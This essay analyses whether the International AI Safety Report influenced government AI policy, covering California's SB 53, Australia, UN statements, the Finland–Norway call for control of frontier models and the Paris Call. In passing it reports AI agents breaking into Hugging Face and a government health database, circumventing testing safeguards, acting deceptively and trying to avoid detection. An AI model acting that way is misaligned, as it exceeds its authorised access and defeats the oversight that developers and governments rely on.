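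California offers the best chance of tracing the Report's categories into law. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced models, and asked a group of academics for advice. Their report of June 2025 cites the International AI Safety Report and repeats its division into malicious, malfunction and systemic risks. Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, whose preamble refers to the academics' work.

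SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a frontier model that does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
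- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Large developers must publish a plan for managing such risks and report serious incidents to the state. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, according to the German Marshall Fund. New York has passed a nearly identical law.

The legislators included the most severe risks from the Report's categories of malicious use and malfunctions, but didn't use the categories themselves. They left out the systemic risks, which can't meet the definition because they don't arise from a single incident. Although the academics used the Report to describe the problem, the legislators most likely took their list from the vetoed bill, SB 1047. When Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, three months before the Interim Report, it already covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and crimes that a model commits autonomously.

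### Australia and other smaller countries

The Australian government says on its web page about the 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, that AI systems can be used maliciously, can malfunction and can pose systemic risks. It gives cyberattacks, misleading information and the labour market as examples. It also names Australia's panel member, Liming Zhu of the national science agency CSIRO, and four Australian organisations that contributed. An official could learn the Report's whole scheme from this page in a minute. But the page only summarises the Report's findings, and no duty or budget depends on its wording.

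Australia committed to setting up an AI safety institute in the first half of 2026. In an agreement with Canada, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists joint research on "mitigating risks of advanced AI systems" and exchanges about evaluation methods. These terms fit the Report's subject, but they would also fit almost any document on AI safety since the Bletchley summit.

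Many governments start from a different problem. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from the General Assembly that September. South Korea's president proposed a "Global AI Universal Basic Society" in which everyone would benefit from AI in areas such as health care and housing. Pakistan supported slowing the development of the most advanced models but warned that this "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". In the more than 1,500 written submissions that organisers received before the UN's Global Dialogue in July, governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

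### What each explanation would predict

Governments and the Report share some concerns, and there are three possible explanations. Governments may have taken these concerns from the Report. Both may have drawn on earlier sources, especially the preparations for the Bletchley summit. Or incidents may have alarmed governments regardless of what the scientists wrote. The evidence would look somewhat different in each case.

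| Explanation | Dates | Citations | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Report supplied the account | New policy follows an edition of the Report | Texts name the Report | Terms that are distinctive to the Report, such as "malfunctions" |
| Common earlier sources | The terms appear before May 2024 | Texts name Bletchley, or nothing | "Misuse", "control", "frontier AI" |
| Incidents | New policy follows an incident within weeks | Texts refer to events | Descriptions of what AI systems did |

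These explanations are compatible, since an incident might prompt an official to consult a report published months earlier. Influence can also leave no written trace. Bengio told Transformer before the New Delhi summit that international coordination "can be informal", and policy documents will not cite a conversation between two officials who have both read the Report.

The British and Californian texts are evidence that governments and the Report drew on the same earlier sources, because a very similar list of risks existed in both places before the Interim Report. The Australian web page is evidence of the Report's influence, but only because the page is about the Report.

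The most direct testimony for the Report's influence comes from a meeting of AI policy specialists on 23 July 2026, which Tanner and colleagues summarise. Participants saw growing agreement across international forums about risks, including those involving jobs, biosecurity, human autonomy, deepfakes and cyberattacks. They attributed this partly to major reports such as the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report. The remarks are anonymous, and people who work on AI governance may overestimate how much ministers read. But some of these subjects, particularly human autonomy, are not prominent in the Bletchley Declaration, so earlier sources explain the agreement on them less well.

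### The September call

On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a short appeal at the United Nations. At launch it had 22 signatories from 20 countries (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026), including the president of the European Commission. The appeal is the best test of the three explanations because governments wrote it outside the summit series, about the severe risks the Report describes, and soon after a run of serious incidents.

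The full text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), starts with the benefits of AI and then explains that leaders are worried because AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". This fairly describes the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) says the text refers to that break-in, although the official version names no company. The next sentence mentions warnings from "leading scientists and executives". The signatories don't name any scientific report.

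Their demands are more specific than those of any AI summit. They want companies to be required to test models before deployment and to let independent evaluators examine them. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also call on UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross "capability thresholds". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call isn't binding and that the thresholds are undefined.

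The wording is weak evidence that the Report was the source. The signatories use "frontier AI", the Bletchley term, while the Report uses "general-purpose AI". Ministers had already proposed thresholds in Seoul. The signatories also use "emerging risks", which the 2026 Report uses to define its scope, but the phrase is too common to be strong evidence. The Report's three categories do not appear. According to InfoCom, Stubb listed his worries as biological weapons made with AI's help, cyberattacks by AI agents, and lethal autonomous systems. The Report has sections on the first two but not on autonomous weapons.

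The list of signatories also suggests that familiarity with the Report did not lead governments to sign. If it had, the countries represented on the Report's panel should have been among the first. About half of the original signatories had nominees on the panel, including Australia, Germany and Singapore. Norway and Finland had none of their own, though Finland was indirectly represented through the EU. The United States, China, Britain and France had all helped to set up the Report, but did not sign at the launch.

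Other documents may have contributed more than the Report. Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, notes that the proposal resembles a global body that Anthropic had suggested. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, issued a year earlier, had warned that meaningful human control would become harder to exert and that some systems had behaved deceptively. According to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Norwegian and Finnish appeal together with a paper on loss of human control that the UN panel released the same day. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes him describing that panel, which is newer than the Report, as a source of evidence on AI's risks.

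Bengio also co-chairs that body, so some of the Report's influence may have reached the UN through him and others who have worked on both. At least part of the credit for that belongs to these experts rather than to the Report.

### Did incidents move governments?

The political scientist Thomas Birkland defines a "focusing event" as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn of at almost the same time. The Hugging Face break-in fits most of this definition. It did limited damage but showed that something worse was possible. The timing fits less well, because new revelations kept the story going after Hugging Face disclosed the attack in mid-July, and the fullest accounts of what the agents had done came out only in late August.

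The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that on 23 September, during the UN meetings, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. He had signed the appeal two days earlier, possibly already knowing about the intrusion. The Security Council held its first session specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, the same day as the disclosure.

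By the UN's count, 128 of 194 national statements in the General Assembly mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. A similar count from the UN envoy Gill suggests that most of the increase came in a single year. The 2026 Report, the first report of the UN panel and the incidents all fell in that year, so the count can't separate their effects. But the 2025 Report had been available for eight months before the 2025 speeches, and there was no comparable jump then.

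The same comparison applies to the February 2025 Paris summit. Afterward, the physicist Max Tegmark told Olson that the delegates should at least have addressed the security concerns in the newly published Report, which they had not done. Olson warned governments not to wait for a calamity before acting. Those that had the evidence in 2025 but called for binding tests only in 2026 seem to have done roughly that, although the evidence grew stronger in the meantime.

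Bengio himself relied on incidents when he addressed the Security Council. He began by telling members that AI agents had recently taken actions "that would be crimes if committed by a human" and had tried to avoid detection (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Speakers naturally choose the most vivid evidence, but Bengio, who chairs the Report, evidently expected a few weeks of events to persuade diplomats better than three years of assessments.

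Concern about the most advanced models was already rising in June, before the break-in, which counts against giving the incidents all the credit. At the G7 summit that month, Macron called on wealthy democracies to regulate these systems together, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for an international forum to draw up guardrails. The immediate background was the power of the new models and the American restrictions on them. Little of what the leaders said made it into their texts, however. Tanner and colleagues describe nine G7 declarations, in which the most prominent commitments on AI were about protecting children.

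Governments drew different conclusions from the same incidents. Norway and Finland wanted mandatory testing and an international institution. The United States agreed a voluntary accord with its companies and an incident channel with China, while its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". An incident can make a government act, but the government still has to decide what kind of problem it was. A minister could have treated the Hugging Face break-in as a computer crime, as negligence by one company or as an early case of loss of control.

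Some governments held two definitions of the problem at once. Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and the EU joined the American-led technology partnership Pax Silica in June, at a summit focused on AI as an economic opportunity, and their leaders signed the appeal for control in September. They may have seen no contradiction, since a country can want both chips and safety tests. Their support for both suggests that the incidents gave these governments a second problem without replacing the first.

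### The wording of the Paris Call

The Paris Call of November 2026 is the strongest case for direct borrowing from the Report, because it names both malicious use and loss of control. Bengio attended the meeting that produced it. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that evaluations of malicious use are to focus on cybersecurity and on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons.

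This list matches the EU's Code of Practice better than it matches the Report. The Code covers nuclear and radiological weapons, which the Report's section on biological and chemical weapons does not. Of the six countries that signed at the launch, three belong to the EU and a fourth, Norway, follows many of its rules. The term "malicious use" is also older than the Report, and appears in the title of a well-known 2018 paper, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

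The signatories use "systemic" in yet another way. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* quotes their aim of preventing "cascading systemic risks", which sounds like the financial sense of the term. Someone who took the term from the Report would probably not use it that way. The Paris Call seems to have come from people who knew the Report, the Code and each other, and who wrote it in terms they had all used for years.

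### If the Report had never existed

Earlier sources probably supplied most of the words, and incidents probably largely determined when governments acted. The Report collected the evidence that made severe risks respectable to talk about. Before 2024, an official who raised loss of control could cite a few famous scientists and a declaration, and by 2026 could also cite a large international assessment. That probably made it easier to interpret the break-in as a warning about control, and not just as a crime, but no published document shows an official doing so because of the Report.

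Any account of what governments would have used without the Report is a matter of judgement. They would probably have kept the two risk categories from Bletchley, misuse and loss of control, which were already in the declaration, the British institute's work and the first Californian bill. The EU would have had nearly the same AI Act, which is older than the Interim Report. Its Code would probably have been similar too, because the experts who drafted it would have held the same views. Companies' own safety frameworks would have supplied the thresholds. The UN panel would probably still exist, because governments promised it in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, but it would have started without people who had already produced two assessments together.

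Smaller governments would have lost more without the Report. Australia could have written its own summary of the risks, but many countries on the panel have few specialists and would have had to choose between material from companies, campaigners, and the American, British or Chinese governments. The heading "malfunctions" might never have become common, and loss of control would then have remained a separate and stranger-sounding danger. The "evidence dilemma" would not have had its name. These contributions helped officials understand AI, but governments could have written nearly all the national texts discussed here without them.
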